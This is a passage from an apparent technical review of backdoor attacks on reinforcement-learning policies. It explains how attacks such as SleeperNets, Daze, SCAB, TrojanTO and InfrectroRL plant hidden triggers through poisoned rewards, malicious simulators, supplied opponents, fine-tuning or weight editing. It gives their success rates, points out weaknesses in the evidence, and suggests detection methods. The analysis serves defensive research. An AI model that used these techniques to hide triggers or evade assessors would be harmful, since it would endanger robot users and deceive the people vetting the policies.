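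The proofs make the strong assumptions that triggered observations never overlap with clean ones and that each corresponds to exactly one clean observation. They also assume that the adversary knows the policy's true values, which change as it learns, and that training reaches an optimal policy. In practice, the adversary waits until an episode has finished and estimates each value from the rewards that followed, which is why SleeperNets needs outer-loop access to stored episodes. The theorems also do not establish how much training or poisoning a neural network will need, which has to be determined by experiment.

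Rathbun and colleagues compared the attacks in six environments, using PPO and the same hand-made triggers throughout. The table gives attack success rates.

| Environment | Poisoning budget | SleeperNets | TrojDRL, no action changes | BadRL, hand-made trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Q*bert | 0.03% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% |
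| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |
| Safety Car | 0.5% | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% |

The SleeperNets policies kept at least 96.5% of a clean policy's return. Because the adversary stopped poisoning whenever the backdoor was working perfectly, the poisoning rate was sometimes far below the budget, such as 0.001% in Breakout. The comparison somewhat favours SleeperNets, since each figure is the best result among the settings tried, and more settings were tried for SleeperNets.

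In a variation on Car Racing with the bonus held at 10, SleeperNets had a success rate of 22.3% when the adversary subtracted none of the future value, 73.7% when it subtracted half, and 100% when it subtracted all. In some other environments the attack succeeded without any subtraction, so subtracting matters most where later rewards would otherwise outweigh the bonus.

The subtraction could also expose the attack. In the Start example, the adversary would have to record a reward of $-99c$ in a task where rewards are normally about $c$. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that a victim who scans for outliers might notice such values.

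### Keeping rewards within their normal range

Many tasks have known reward limits, and a victim can enforce them by clipping any reward outside the range. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) report in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that earlier attacks fail under this defence. Their alternative, Q-Incept, alters the record of what the agent did. The adversary looks for past actions that led to high returns, inserts the trigger into the observations that preceded them, and replaces the recorded actions with the target action. The policy then learns from a record that credits the target action with a return that a different action earned. They prove that this approach can achieve both high attack success and good performance when the trigger is absent, on any task.

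In a later comparison by Rathbun and colleagues, Q-Incept had success rates of 99.2% to 100% on four Atari games at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. On three of the games, the poisoned policies scored about as well as clean ones or better. On Pacman they averaged 457 points against 629 for clean policies, but the clean policies' scores varied so much between runs that the difference may be noise.

Because of attacks like Q-Incept, plausible rewards in a training record are weak evidence that nobody tampered with the training. An assessor would learn more by comparing the actions in that record with a separate log of the actions the environment received, because Q-Incept would cause mismatches between them.

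### A simulator that never receives the rewards

The simulator attack by Rathbun and colleagues, called Daze, works without access to the rewards. It relies on the fact that in almost any task worth training for, acting at random is worse than acting on purpose. In symbols, for a reasonable policy $\pi$,

$$V_\pi(s) > \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \mathcal{U}(A)}\big[Q_\pi(s, a')\big]$$

where $\mathcal{U}(A)$ means that the agent picks an action uniformly at random.

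Occasionally the malicious simulator adds the trigger to an observation. If the agent responds with anything other than the target action, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for a few steps. The agent drives badly or falls over, and the victim's own reward code, working correctly, gives it a low score. If the agent chooses the target action, the simulator does not carry it out. It returns the same observation without the trigger, and the episode continues normally.

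During training, the simulator intervenes on triggered steps so that the target action never has any effect. The policy learns that choosing this action is safe, and the real consequences appear only after deployment.

Two theorems show that any policy that is optimal in the malicious simulator takes the target action whenever the trigger appears and is also optimal at the original task. The main assumption is that random action is never part of an optimal policy. Rathbun and colleagues argue that occasional exceptions, such as a choice between two equally short routes, matter little as long as the agent soon reaches a situation where random commands would hurt its performance.

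The figures below are attack success rates on continuous control tasks, where the agent sets quantities such as motor forces. The first three tasks are standard benchmarks, and the last two simulate tasks for real robots. Every attack used a poisoning rate of 1%.

| Task | Daze | TrojDRL, adapted | SleeperNets, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% |
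| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% |

The two rival attacks were designed for tasks with a short list of possible actions, and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them. Their low scores may therefore reflect the adaptation more than the effectiveness of altered rewards in general. On four Atari games, where no adaptation was necessary, SleeperNets reached 100% and Daze 97.6% to 99.9%, both at a poisoning rate of 0.3%.

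Daze policies performed close to clean ones in most tasks. Among the five continuous tasks, the largest shortfall was in Waiter, where the average return was 393, compared with 441 for the clean policy. The stated poisoning rates understate the interference because they exclude the steps on which the simulator executed random commands. Those steps added 0.2% to 2.3% in the continuous tasks and up to 0.23% in the Atari games.

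More poisoning did not reliably make the attack stronger. In Hopper, lengthening the period of random commands raised success from 40.3% to 95.6% at a poisoning rate of 1%, but doubling the rate to 2% at the standard length lowered success from 92.4% to 85.8%. A barely visible amount of tampering can therefore still produce a strong backdoor.

The attack also worked with other learning algorithms, which matters because a simulator developer cannot know which one a customer will use. Its success rate was at least 99.5% with TD3, an algorithm for continuous control. With DQN, which learns a value for each possible action, the rate was 96.5% on Q*bert but 74.1% on Breakout, both at 0.3%.

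In the logs of a Daze run, the triggers and random commands could pass for domain randomisation, the common practice of adding noise to a simulator's images and to the agent's commands so that the policy will cope with imperfect hardware. Noise added for that purpose, however, should not depend on how the agent has just responded to a particular pattern. Rathbun and colleagues suggest looking for such correlations, but they have not built a detector.

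### An opponent that only plays the game

Liu and colleagues call their attack through a ready-made opponent SCAB, short for supply-chain backdoor.

The supplied opponent contains one policy trained to win and another trained to lose as fast as possible. It normally uses the winning policy. Occasionally it stops moving for four steps, which is the trigger, and then checks whether the victim responds with the target sequence, such as four steps without moving. A small network infers the victim's moves from the opponent's view of the game with over 99.5% accuracy. If the victim responded as intended, the opponent switches to its losing policy until the victim has gained a set amount. In Pong it avoids the ball, and in Boxing it moves its head into the victim's fist. The victim's rewards are genuine, but the opponent makes them follow the target sequence.

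Liu and colleagues summarise the result as a peak success rate above 90% and an 80% fall in the victim's returns, with 3% of the data corrupted, but the full results vary a good deal. The table shows how often the trigger produced the whole target sequence for victims with and without an LSTM. Victims without one could use only the last ten frames.

| Game | PPO, no memory | PPO, LSTM | DQN, no memory | DQN, LSTM |
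|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 34.4% | 48.0% | 31.4% | 39.0% |
| Surround | 67.3% | 83.2% | 53.4% | 84.4% |
| Boxing | 35.0% | 91.3% | 33.8% | 86.5% |

Only one of the twelve combinations exceeds 90%. Memory probably helps because the reward for responding arrives later, through the opponent's bad play. The type of game also matters, because a Pong player can do well while paying little attention to the opponent, but a boxer cannot. The supplied opponent also has more influence over the score in Boxing.

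The damage depends on how often the adversary uses the trigger. In the most successful Boxing case, the victim's average return fell from 82.6 to 67.9 when the opponent spent 10% of its time steps on the trigger, and to 13.1 (an 84% drop) when it spent 30%. In Surround, the equivalent victim lost half its return when the opponent spent 10% of its time steps on the trigger.

SCAB's 3% is the probability that the opponent begins a trigger while playing normally, so it is not comparable with a 3% poisoning rate in an attack that alters individual observations. If that probability applies at every step, as the published pseudocode indicates, the four-step triggers and the deliberate losing that follows would together take up roughly a tenth of play or more.

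The backdoor also sometimes had side effects. Pong victims without memory, trained with PPO, averaged 18.9 points against a normal opponent without an attack and 15.3 after the 3% attack. Liu and colleagues argue that training curves with and without the attack look alike. A developer with no clean run for comparison might well accept 15.3, but one who knew what score to expect would have reason to investigate.

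The method can also be used in cooperative games, where the supplied agent is the victim's partner. The partner plays badly when the victim fails to respond to the trigger, so the victim learns to respond and avoid the penalty. Liu and colleagues report that this works in a four-player volleyball version of Pong. In the competitive version, with a single victim, the trigger succeeded 42.1% of the time.

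The opponent in SCAB must keep track of its own score and switch between policies, which takes more than a plain neural network. A team that accepts opponents only as weights and loads them into its own code would therefore block the attack in its present form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future work could remove it or hide it in the network's architecture.

### Tests on physical robots

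Nearly all of these results come from simulation, where the trigger looks the same every time. A real robot's camera records the trigger from varying distances and angles and in varying light, while the robot's other sensors supply readings that the adversary does not control.

Rathbun and colleagues transferred two Daze policies to real machines. A small wheeled robot had to wait for another robot before crossing an intersection, and a larger one had to carry a ball on a plate to a table. Both used depth cameras, and the trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling. The robots completed their tasks when the trigger was absent. When it was present, the small robot drove into the other robot, and the larger one spun left, crashed into a wall and dropped the ball.

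This shows that a backdoor learned in a simulator can survive the move to hardware, but not how reliably, because the hardware evidence consists of videos and speed measurements from pairs of runs, with and without the trigger. The success rates of 92.3% and 93.2% for these tasks come from simulation. The researchers also made the real rooms closely resemble the simulated ones, with similar dimensions and flat walls, and varied the trigger's size and position during training.

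Huang and colleagues report success rates on a physical robot, with a poisoning rate of 5% for each attack. They fine-tuned a finished policy, so their results are evidence about whether triggers work on hardware, not about training from scratch.

| Attack | Success with PPO | Success with TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| SleeperNets | 21.3% | 11.9% |
| TrojDRL | 34.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 57.0% | 46.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | 83.5% | 76.3% |

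SleeperNets came last, although it had succeeded every time in six simulated environments. Its theorems cover what the policy does when it observes the trigger, but they cannot guarantee that a printed patch on a floor will produce the same observation as the patch used in training.

Huang and colleagues addressed this by training on a family of patches generated with a diffusion model (a type of image generator) and by varying the patches' size, brightness and contrast. Replacing the family with one fixed patch cut their success rate from 83.5% to 43.4%. Leaving out the visual variation cut it to 56.7%, and poisoning random steps instead of those with the largest advantages cut it to 51.6%. Their method thus seems to differ from the others mainly in its trigger and its choice of steps, and an adversary could probably combine both with other ways of altering training.

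A low success rate on hardware is only partly reassuring, because a robot may encounter the trigger repeatedly, and some robots could injure someone in a single activation. If a robot passes a patch on the floor ten times, and each pass independently has a 21.3% chance of activating the backdoor, the chance of at least one activation is about 91%.

### How little access is enough

An attack's success rate does not fall steadily as the adversary's access shrinks. BackdooRL's attacker constructs the victim's policy, while SCAB's attacker only plays against it. Yet when Liu and colleagues compared the two attacks on the same Boxing policy, each limited to a nominal 3%, BackdooRL succeeded 93.6% of the time and SCAB 91.3%. On Atari games, Daze nearly matched SleeperNets without access to rewards.

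Except for BackdooRL, which relies on imitation, the attacks require an adversary who can make a recognisable pattern appear during training and can make what follows depend on the agent's response, or at least seem to depend on it in the training record. The most direct way to create this dependence is to alter rewards, but the adversary can also take away the agent's control of its robot or lose a game on purpose.

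Narrower access restricts what the adversary can plant. An adversary who supplies a training opponent can use only legal moves as a trigger, so whoever activates the backdoor later must take part in the same game or traffic. The attack also requires a victim policy with enough memory and enough incentive to track its opponent. A simulator developer can choose almost any visible pattern but must guess which patterns and actions will matter in a task they have never seen. Someone who can read the rewards and stored episodes can pick the most damaging moments. An adversary cannot use an opponent to attack a warehouse robot that trains alone, but the simulator remains a serious concern.

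## What an adversary can plant in a policy that is already trained

An adversary who had no part in training a policy can still tamper with it afterward, either by training it further (a fine-tuning attack) or by changing its parameters directly (a weight-editing attack). Both methods require a copy of the weights and a way to get the altered copy into use. Dai and colleagues developed TrojanTO, a fine-tuning attack, and Vyas and colleagues developed InfrectroRL, a weight-editing attack.

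### Fine-tuning a policy that learned from recordings

The policies that TrojanTO attacks learn to continue recorded trajectories, much as a language model learns to continue text. At each step, the network predicts the next action from the most recent observations and actions and the return-to-go, which is the total reward still to come. During training, the return-to-go comes from the recording. When the policy is deployed, the operator sets a target for the total reward at the start, and the software subtracts each reward received. Dai and colleagues attacked the Decision Transformer, a foundational network of this kind, and two later designs, the Graph Decision Transformer and the Decision ConvFormer.

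The adversary starts from the finished policy $\pi$ and looks for an altered policy $\tilde\pi$ that minimises

$$\sum_t \big\|\tilde\pi(h_t^\delta) - a^\dagger\big\| + \lambda\, \big\|\tilde\pi(h_t) - \pi(h_t)\big\|$$

Here $h_t$ is the recent history that the policy receives at step $t$, $h_t^\delta$ is the same history with the trigger added to the latest observation, and $a^\dagger$ is the target action. The first term trains the policy to take the target action when the trigger is present. The second keeps it close to the original policy otherwise, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

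The second term is stricter than the definition by Kiourti and colleagues, which requires only a similar total reward on clean episodes. A policy that satisfied the second term perfectly would take the same actions as the original on clean observations, so a step-by-step comparison would show no difference. In practice, Dai and colleagues trained the policy to match the recorded actions, not the original policy's outputs, so poor recordings can make it deviate from the original. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, using the shortest recordings instead of longer ones cut a combined score for attack success and clean performance from 0.67 to 0.13.

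The attack alternates between adjusting the trigger and adjusting the policy. When Dai and colleagues fixed the trigger before fine-tuning, average success fell from 71.9% to 50.7%. The trigger the attack produces is a set of unusual values in three sensor readings, with no obvious physical meaning, so whoever activates it would probably have to tamper with the sensor data. They left camera images, where a trigger could be an ordinary object, to future work.

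The attack's stated budget is 0.3% of trajectories, which is ten trajectories against an average of 3,318 in the study's six datasets. For individual tasks, the share ranges from 0.1% to 1.7%. These figures are not comparable with the poisoning rates of full-training attacks, because the ten trajectories never enter the victim's data. The adversary trains on them privately, and every batch of that training includes a poisoned copy. The budget therefore measures how much data an adversary must collect, and an audit of the original dataset would find no poisoned data.

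Dai and colleagues point out that an adversary could collect ten episodes by running the downloaded policy, which would look like a routine check that it had loaded properly. In their experiments, however, they took the ten episodes from the original datasets. They did not test whether the attack works equally well with episodes that an outsider would have to record.

### Why changing the rewards made no difference

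In PPO, the advantage decides which actions become more likely, so an adversary who alters rewards can steer the update. The policies in TrojanTO learn by minimising a different quantity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (\hat a_t - a_t)^2\Big]$$

The training loss is the average squared difference between the predicted action $\hat a_t$ and the recorded action $a_t$. Rewards affect the loss only through the return-to-go, which is one of the network's inputs. If an adversary replaces a recorded action with the target action, the network learns to produce the target action regardless of the reward recorded with it.

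Dai and colleagues checked this by attaching different rewards to the target action during fine-tuning. Attack success and clean performance followed much the same course whatever the reward, in all three network designs, on Hopper and on the two-legged Walker2d. The experiment shows that altered rewards add nothing to this attack, although it used only one target action, which was among the easiest to plant. Because they always set the desired action as well as the reward, it doesn't directly test an adversary who can change only rewards. The training objective suggests that such an adversary would achieve little.

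### Results by task and by target action

The table shows attack success followed by clean performance, averaged over three target actions and three random seeds.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Graph Decision Transformer | Decision ConvFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 36.2% / 88.2% | 50.8% / 76.6% | 93.1% / 85.4% |
| Half Cheetah | 100% / 98.2% | 96.7% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Walker2d | 99.0% / 92.6% | 41.8% / 100% | 99.5% / 98.2% |
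| AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze) | 29.6% / 84.3% | 33.4% / 96.3% | 57.2% / 88.4% |
| Kitchen (a robot arm) | 96.9% / 45.5% | 88.9% / 88.7% | 96.0% / 98.2% |
| Pen (a robot hand turning a pen) | 66.1% / 100% | 66.7% / 97.6% | 42.8% / 98.4% |

Overall, TrojanTO succeeded 71.9% of the time, and the policies kept 91.4% of their clean performance. In the same study, the offline attack by Gong and colleagues succeeded 36.9% of the time on average, and the policies kept 79.2% of their clean performance, even though that attack altered 10% of the trajectories. The comparison favours TrojanTO because Gong and colleagues designed their attack to make a policy fail generally, not to produce a particular action.

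The backdoor was not always well hidden. In Kitchen, the Decision Transformer lost more than half its clean performance, which an ordinary test would reveal to anyone who knew the expected score. More data helped with this problem on Hopper. With 100 trajectories instead of ten, clean performance rose from 87% to 99%, while attack success barely changed, going from 65% to 67%. (These figures cover only two of the three network designs.)

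Success also varies widely between target actions, which the averages don't show. In preliminary tests on Walker2d, success was 11.0% when the target was zero for every motor, 99.3% for the maximum, and 100% for the minimum. Those tests used the attack by Gong and colleagues at a 10% poisoning rate, so they show how hard the targets are, not what TrojanTO can do. The gap is probably because motor commands have limits. A large enough change in one direction brings a command to its limit, but a value in the middle of the range requires precision, and every motor must be within tolerance at once.

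TrojanTO reduced this dependence but did not remove it. Across all tasks and networks, it succeeded 97.9% of the time when the target was the maximum for every motor, but only 55.0% of the time when the target was a series of evenly increasing values (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on). On Walker2d, the Decision Transformer learned each of the three targets at least 97% of the time. The Graph Decision Transformer learned the maximum every time, but the other two only 14.5% and 11.0% of the time.

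The test itself may explain part of the shortfall. In Pen, which has 24 action components, no attack produced the evenly increasing target. If the series continues at the same step through all 24 components, its later values exceed 1, the largest value an action can take, so no policy could have produced it.

The success rate also depended on which three sensor readings carried the trigger, ranging from 0% to 91.5% on Half Cheetah and from 1.3% to 88.0% on Walker2d. The main experiments used the readings that had worked best. Dai and colleagues tried to use the network's gradients to predict which readings would work well but could not, so an adversary would have to rely on trial and error.

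These limits are only modestly reassuring to an assessor, because full power to every motor is one of the easiest target actions to plant and potentially one of the most dangerous. In another test, showing the trigger for five consecutive steps cut the policy's return to 77% of normal, and showing it for ten cut the return to about 2%. Dai and colleagues also planted a version in which one appearance of the trigger caused the target action for up to 15 further steps. The network's memory of about 20 steps limits how long this effect can last.

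### A pathway that stays silent

InfrectroRL requires no training or recorded data. It uses the fact that many neurons in a network output zero until the weighted sum of their inputs passes a threshold. The adversary takes over one neuron in each layer and links them into a chain. The first neuron takes input only from the part of the observation where the trigger will appear, and outputs zero unless that part closely matches the trigger. The neurons after it amplify the signal, and the last one favours the target action and suppresses the alternatives.

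On a clean observation, the chain contributes nothing and the rest of the network calculates as before. But the neurons in the chain no longer perform their original function, so the altered policy behaves like the original with those neurons removed, which Vyas and colleagues call the pruned policy. How much performance it loses depends on how much those neurons mattered.

The paper gives an upper limit on this loss. Write $J$ for a policy's expected discounted return, $\pi$ for the original policy and $\pi_p$ for the pruned one. Then

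$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi_p)| \le 2 r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{B}{\sigma(1-\gamma)}\right]$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. In this formula $\delta$ is not the trigger but a limit on how differently the two policies move from one state to the next. $B$ measures how strongly the removed connections could affect the output, and $\sigma$ measures the randomness in the policy's actions. If the removed connections were weak and the two policies move through the task in nearly the same way, the loss in clean performance must be small.

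The bound is loose at ordinary settings. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the right-hand side becomes $2r_{\max}(9{,}900\,\delta + 100\,B/\sigma)$. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, no two policies can differ in value by more than $100\,r_{\max}$, so the bound adds no information unless $\delta$ is below about 0.005, even if $B$ is zero. Vyas and colleagues do not calculate the bound for their Atari policies.

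The proof also covers a simpler case than the experiments. It assumes a network with one hidden layer that samples continuous actions around a mean, whereas Atari agents choose from a short list of buttons. Vyas and colleagues say the result extends easily to more layers, but they leave convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, to future work. The proof removes the influence of a single input, while the attack takes over a neuron in every layer.

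The result that Vyas and colleagues present as a guarantee about "detectability" concerns only the average score on clean observations. A tester who compares scores may miss a small loss, but comparing the weights with a clean original would still show which neurons had changed.

### Six Atari games

The better evidence comes from Vyas and colleagues, who compared InfrectroRL with two full-training attacks, TrojDRL and BadRL, on six games. Each cell lists attack success, then clean performance.

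| Game | TrojDRL | BadRL | InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 98.85% / 98.66% | 100% / 99.70% | 99.25% / 100% |
| Breakout | 26.90% / 94.86% | 89.92% / 95.44% | 99.86% / 100% |
| Q*bert | 32.87% / 78.04% | 49.76% / 75.56% | 100% / 85.21% |
| Space Invaders | 26.80% / 95.49% | 99.84% / 78.72% | 100% / 100% |
| Seaquest | 99.47% / 76.20% | 100% / 92.25% | 100% / 87.25% |
| Beam Rider | 100% / 89.97% | 100% / 95.21% | 100% / 94.36% |

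InfrectroRL succeeded at least 99.25% of the time in every game, and its policies kept between 85% and 100% of their clean performance. It also got past both of the published defences that Vyas and colleagues tested it against. InfrectroRL's lead over BadRL in attack success comes almost entirely from Breakout and Q*bert. The Q*bert lead depends on Vyas and colleagues' own run of BadRL, which succeeded about 50% of the time, whereas Cui and colleagues, who developed BadRL, had reported 100%. On Seaquest and Beam Rider, BadRL matched InfrectroRL's success and preserved slightly more clean performance.

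A high attack success rate did not always mean the most damage. In Space Invaders, the triggered InfrectroRL policy took the target action every time and lost 73.4% of its score, while the triggered BadRL policy lost 95.7%. Forcing an action does limited harm if that action is harmless in many situations.

The choice of target action mattered less here than for TrojanTO. In tests on four games, every target action reduced the average score by a similar amount. The pathway only has to make one action from a short list outscore the others, whereas TrojanTO has to produce several exact motor commands at once.

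### What the network has already learned

A finished policy is in one respect harder to backdoor than an untrained one. Ma and colleagues argue that a network that learns its task and the backdoor together can divide its capacity between them. In a finished policy, they argue, the weights already serve the task, so the backdoor must compete with it for capacity. They inferred this from how backdoors responded to different training methods. In their experiments, attacks based on altered rewards succeeded only 17.8% of the time on three finished robot policies.

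TrojanTO shows that a fine-tuning attack can succeed despite this competition. This is probably partly because it trains the network directly on the target action, so the policy does not have to discover that action through rewards. Each training step also includes clean examples, which helps preserve the original task.

InfrectroRL avoids the competition because the adversary overwrites part of the network instead of training it. Any harm to the original task depends on whether the overwritten neurons were important to it, and the 15% loss on Q*bert suggests that they sometimes are.

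### What tampering late costs, and what it saves

Ma and colleagues write that adding a backdoor to a trained policy is often "more convenient and cost-effective" than training one from scratch, but they give no cost figures. Vyas and colleagues estimate that InfrectroRL takes minutes on a GPU, while attacks during training take hours or days, but they don't report measurements either. Their estimate is plausible because the Atari policies they edited took 10 million steps to train, and changing a few neurons takes very little arithmetic.

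Tampering with a trained policy takes an attacker much less compute than training a backdoored policy from scratch, as a malicious contractor would. It doesn't necessarily take less than poisoning another team's training run through a malicious simulator or experience buffer, because the victim then supplies nearly all the compute.

| | Poisoning another team's training | Fine-tuning a finished policy | Editing a finished policy's weights |
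|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Some part of the training system | The weights, and a way to distribute the altered copy | Same |
| Data needed | Whatever passes through that part of the system | Ten trajectories in TrojanTO | None in InfrectroRL |
| Adversary's computing | Often little | A further training run | Minutes, by the researchers' estimate |
| Attempts | Usually one, perhaps with no view of the result | As many as the adversary wants | As many as the adversary wants |
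| Evidence left with the victim | Possibly altered training records | A file that differs from the original | A file that differs from the original |

The number of attempts an attacker gets may matter more than their computing power. TrojanTO's success rates vary widely, which would be a serious problem for an attacker with one chance to poison a training run, but would mostly mean more trials for one who can test a private copy of the policy before releasing it.

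Dai and colleagues also argue that cost will make attacks tied to the training run impractical as policies grow. Their experiments don't test this, because the networks they attacked were small enough to train on consumer graphics cards. If developers come to build robots on a few very large policies, the argument will be stronger, and a single altered copy could also reach more users.

### Getting the altered copy into use

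The adversary still has to persuade someone to use the altered file. Vyas and colleagues suggest that the adversary could upload it to a public site under a name similar to the original's. The download count of the fake OpenAI release on Hugging Face suggests that imitations can attract users, though such counts can include automated traffic.

A second route exploits names that users already trust. *Model Namespace Reuse*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that after an author deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register the old name. Software that still requested a model by its author and title could then receive whatever the new owner had uploaded. Unit 42 describes malicious code running on Microsoft's and Google's AI platforms and in thousands of open-source projects, not hidden behaviour in a policy, but an altered policy could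 be distributed the same way.

A victim who has a trustworthy original can defeat either attack by comparing the files. Vyas and colleagues link to public collections of trained Atari agents, where a user could get a clean copy. A fine-tuning attack usually changes most of the weights slightly, which can look like legitimate further training. A weight-editing attack changes a small number of neurons drastically, so a comparison would point almost directly to the backdoor. This defence fails when the original has disappeared, which is a particular risk when an adversary takes over the name of a deleted account.

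### Whether this access is more realistic

Vyas and colleagues overstate the difference between their own attacks and earlier ones when they describe the earlier ones as requiring full access to the training pipeline and their own as working under much tighter constraints. A simulator developer or the supplier of a practice opponent can plant a backdoor with only narrow access to training. Weight editing requires no access to the training run, but it does require complete control over the weights of the copy the victim will use.

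Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 AI practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). Of these, 48.1% said they fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. This suggests that an adversary could realistically reach many teams by supplying an altered model, without access to their data.

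The same survey gives less support to the idea that a company's own finished model is an easier target than its training. Grosse and colleagues found that 71.6% of respondents did not let third parties access their training data, and 75.5% did not let them access the model. By that measure, outsiders had no better access to the finished model than to the data. However, the questions covered only normal access, so the answers do not show how easily an insider or an intruder could reach either one.

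The survey covered AI in general, and reinforcement learning may differ. A language model can serve many purposes, while a policy trained for one robot is often useless on another, so teams may download fewer policies than other models. Dai and colleagues predict that reliance on large, general policies will grow. For now, the claim that late access is more realistic is strongest for a team that downloads a policy or sends one to a contractor for conversion, and weakest for a team that trains its own policy in a public simulator and keeps control of the finished file.

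## The same attacks compared at both stages

Researchers usually study full-training and fine-tuning attacks separately, with different tasks, networks and poisoning budgets, so the attacks' success rates don't show at which stage a backdoor is easier to plant. *Angel or Demon*, by Ma and colleagues, is the only large direct comparison of the two stages. It tests four attacks on policies that started from random weights and on policies that had already learned their task, keeping the tasks, networks and poisoning budgets the same.

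### The baseline results

The comparison covers nine simulated environments. Four are classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Two, Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker (a two-legged robot learning to walk), involve more physics. The other three are robots: the one-legged Hopper, the arm Reacher, and the running Half Cheetah. Across these environments, Ma and colleagues defined 47 backdoor tasks, each pairing one or more triggers with target actions. In one Hopper task, for example, the policy had to apply full torque at every joint when it received a false reading of the body's angle.

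All the policies learned with PPO, and the adversary could alter at most 0.4% of the experience. The four attacks were TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR. UNIDOOR, the researchers' own method, adjusts the backdoor reward during training according to how well the policy is learning the task and the backdoor. The main part of the study had 9,024 runs, covering every combination of two stages, eight training setups, 47 backdoor tasks, four attacks and three random seeds. The table gives the averages for the ordinary training setup.

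| Environments | Attack success, from scratch | Attack success, finished policy | Clean performance, from scratch | Clean performance, finished policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control | 69.8% | 73.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Physics control | 60.8% | 23.4% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Robotic | 59.5% | 17.8% | 86.7% | 74.5% |

On the classic tasks, the stage made little difference. When the policy was already trained, attack success was 37 percentage points lower on the physics tasks and 42 points lower on the robotic tasks. On the robotic tasks, attacks on trained policies also did more harm to ordinary performance, which made them easier to notice. Small losses in performance may not show up in the two scores of 100%, because the measure ignores anything above the task's target score.

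The next table breaks down attack success by method, with the result from scratch first and the result on a finished policy second.

| Attack | Classic control | Physics control | Robotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 67.3% / 74.9% | 54.3% / 18.4% | 97.4% / 34.4% |
| BadRL | 61.3% / 69.8% | 43.5% / 27.7% | 2.5% / 0.5% |
| SleeperNets | 70.5% / 72.4% | 62.0% / 14.9% | 49.3% / 9.9% |
| UNIDOOR | 80.1% / 77.2% | 83.4% / 32.6% | 88.8% / 26.4% |

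BadRL failed on the robots at both stages, so it gives almost no information about the effect of timing there. The average success of the other attacks on the robots falls from 78.5% to 23.6%.

The paper gives conflicting figures for SleeperNets on the physics tasks. Its success rate in training from scratch is 62.0% in one table and 46.0% in another. Using the lower figure would reduce the average for that stage from 60.8% to 56.8%. Its success rate on finished policies is either 10.9% or 14.9%, and only the higher figure produces the published average of 23.4%. Whichever figures are right, average success on the physics tasks is still at least 33 points lower on finished policies than in training from scratch.

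### What the robotic average hides

An attack can have a high success rate even when it has ruined the policy's clean performance. Ma and colleagues also give late results for each robot separately. Each cell lists attack success, then clean performance.

| Attack on a finished policy | Hopper | Reacher | Half Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 78.5% / 2.3% | 3.4% / 100% | 0.0% / 34.0% |
| BadRL | 0.2% / 4.2% | 0.2% / 100% | 0.0% / 42.3% |
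| SleeperNets | 0.2% / 53.8% | 21.1% / 86.7% | 8.4% / 71.5% |
| UNIDOOR | 35.4% / 38.4% | 43.3% / 93.5% | 0.4% / 83.1% |

TrojDRL's 78.5% on Hopper is the highest success rate in the table, but the policy kept only 2.3% of its clean performance. Nobody would deploy a robot that had forgotten how to hop. None of the twelve combinations achieved more than 50% on both measures. (The TrojDRL and BadRL rows average 27.3% and 0.1%, not the 34.4% and 0.5% in the main results, so at least one set of figures contains an error.)

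### An earlier comparison, and policies for several agents

A smaller experiment in the 2025 *UNIDOOR* paper supports the same pattern. Ma and colleagues used their own attack at both stages in the classic and physics environments, planting either one backdoor or several at once.

| Environment | One backdoor, from scratch | One backdoor, finished policy | Several, from scratch | Several, finished policy |
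|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 98.1% | 99.8% | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| Acrobot | 88.5% | 75.6% | 95.6% | 80.2% |
| MountainCar | 72.6% | 80.8% | 71.4% | 74.9% |
| Pendulum | 82.1% | 86.6% | 75.3% | 81.7% |
| Lunar Lander | 91.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 42.6% |
| Bipedal Walker | 89.1% | 33.3% | 79.0% | 33.3% |

The paper reports that success was 10.5 points lower for single backdoors and 1.1 points higher for multiple ones when the attacks targeted finished policies instead of training from scratch. But the from-scratch average covers 13 settings, including harder robotic and multi-agent tasks, while the average for finished policies covers only these six environments. Within the same six environments, success fell by about 12 points for single backdoors and 15 for multiple ones, and nearly all of the decline came from Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker.

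Attack success on Bipedal Walker probably varied between single-backdoor cases rather than being 33.3% in each. Ma and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of clean performance and attack success, which they calculate for each case before averaging. If every case had combined perfect clean performance with 33.3% attack success, this score would have been 0.5. They report 0.333, which is the score we would expect if the attack succeeded completely in a third of cases and failed completely in the rest.

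The 2026 study extends the comparison to two competitive games with several agents, using UNIDOOR with two other learning algorithms. With DDPG, which trains each agent separately, planting the backdoor late reduced success from 66.5% to 40.5% in the game Predator-Prey and from 54.9% to 49.9% in WorldComm. With MADDPG, which trains the agents together, success fell from 65.4% to zero and from 49.7% to 1.1%. Late planting was harder with all three algorithms, although these results cover only four backdoor tasks.

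### Competition inside a trained network

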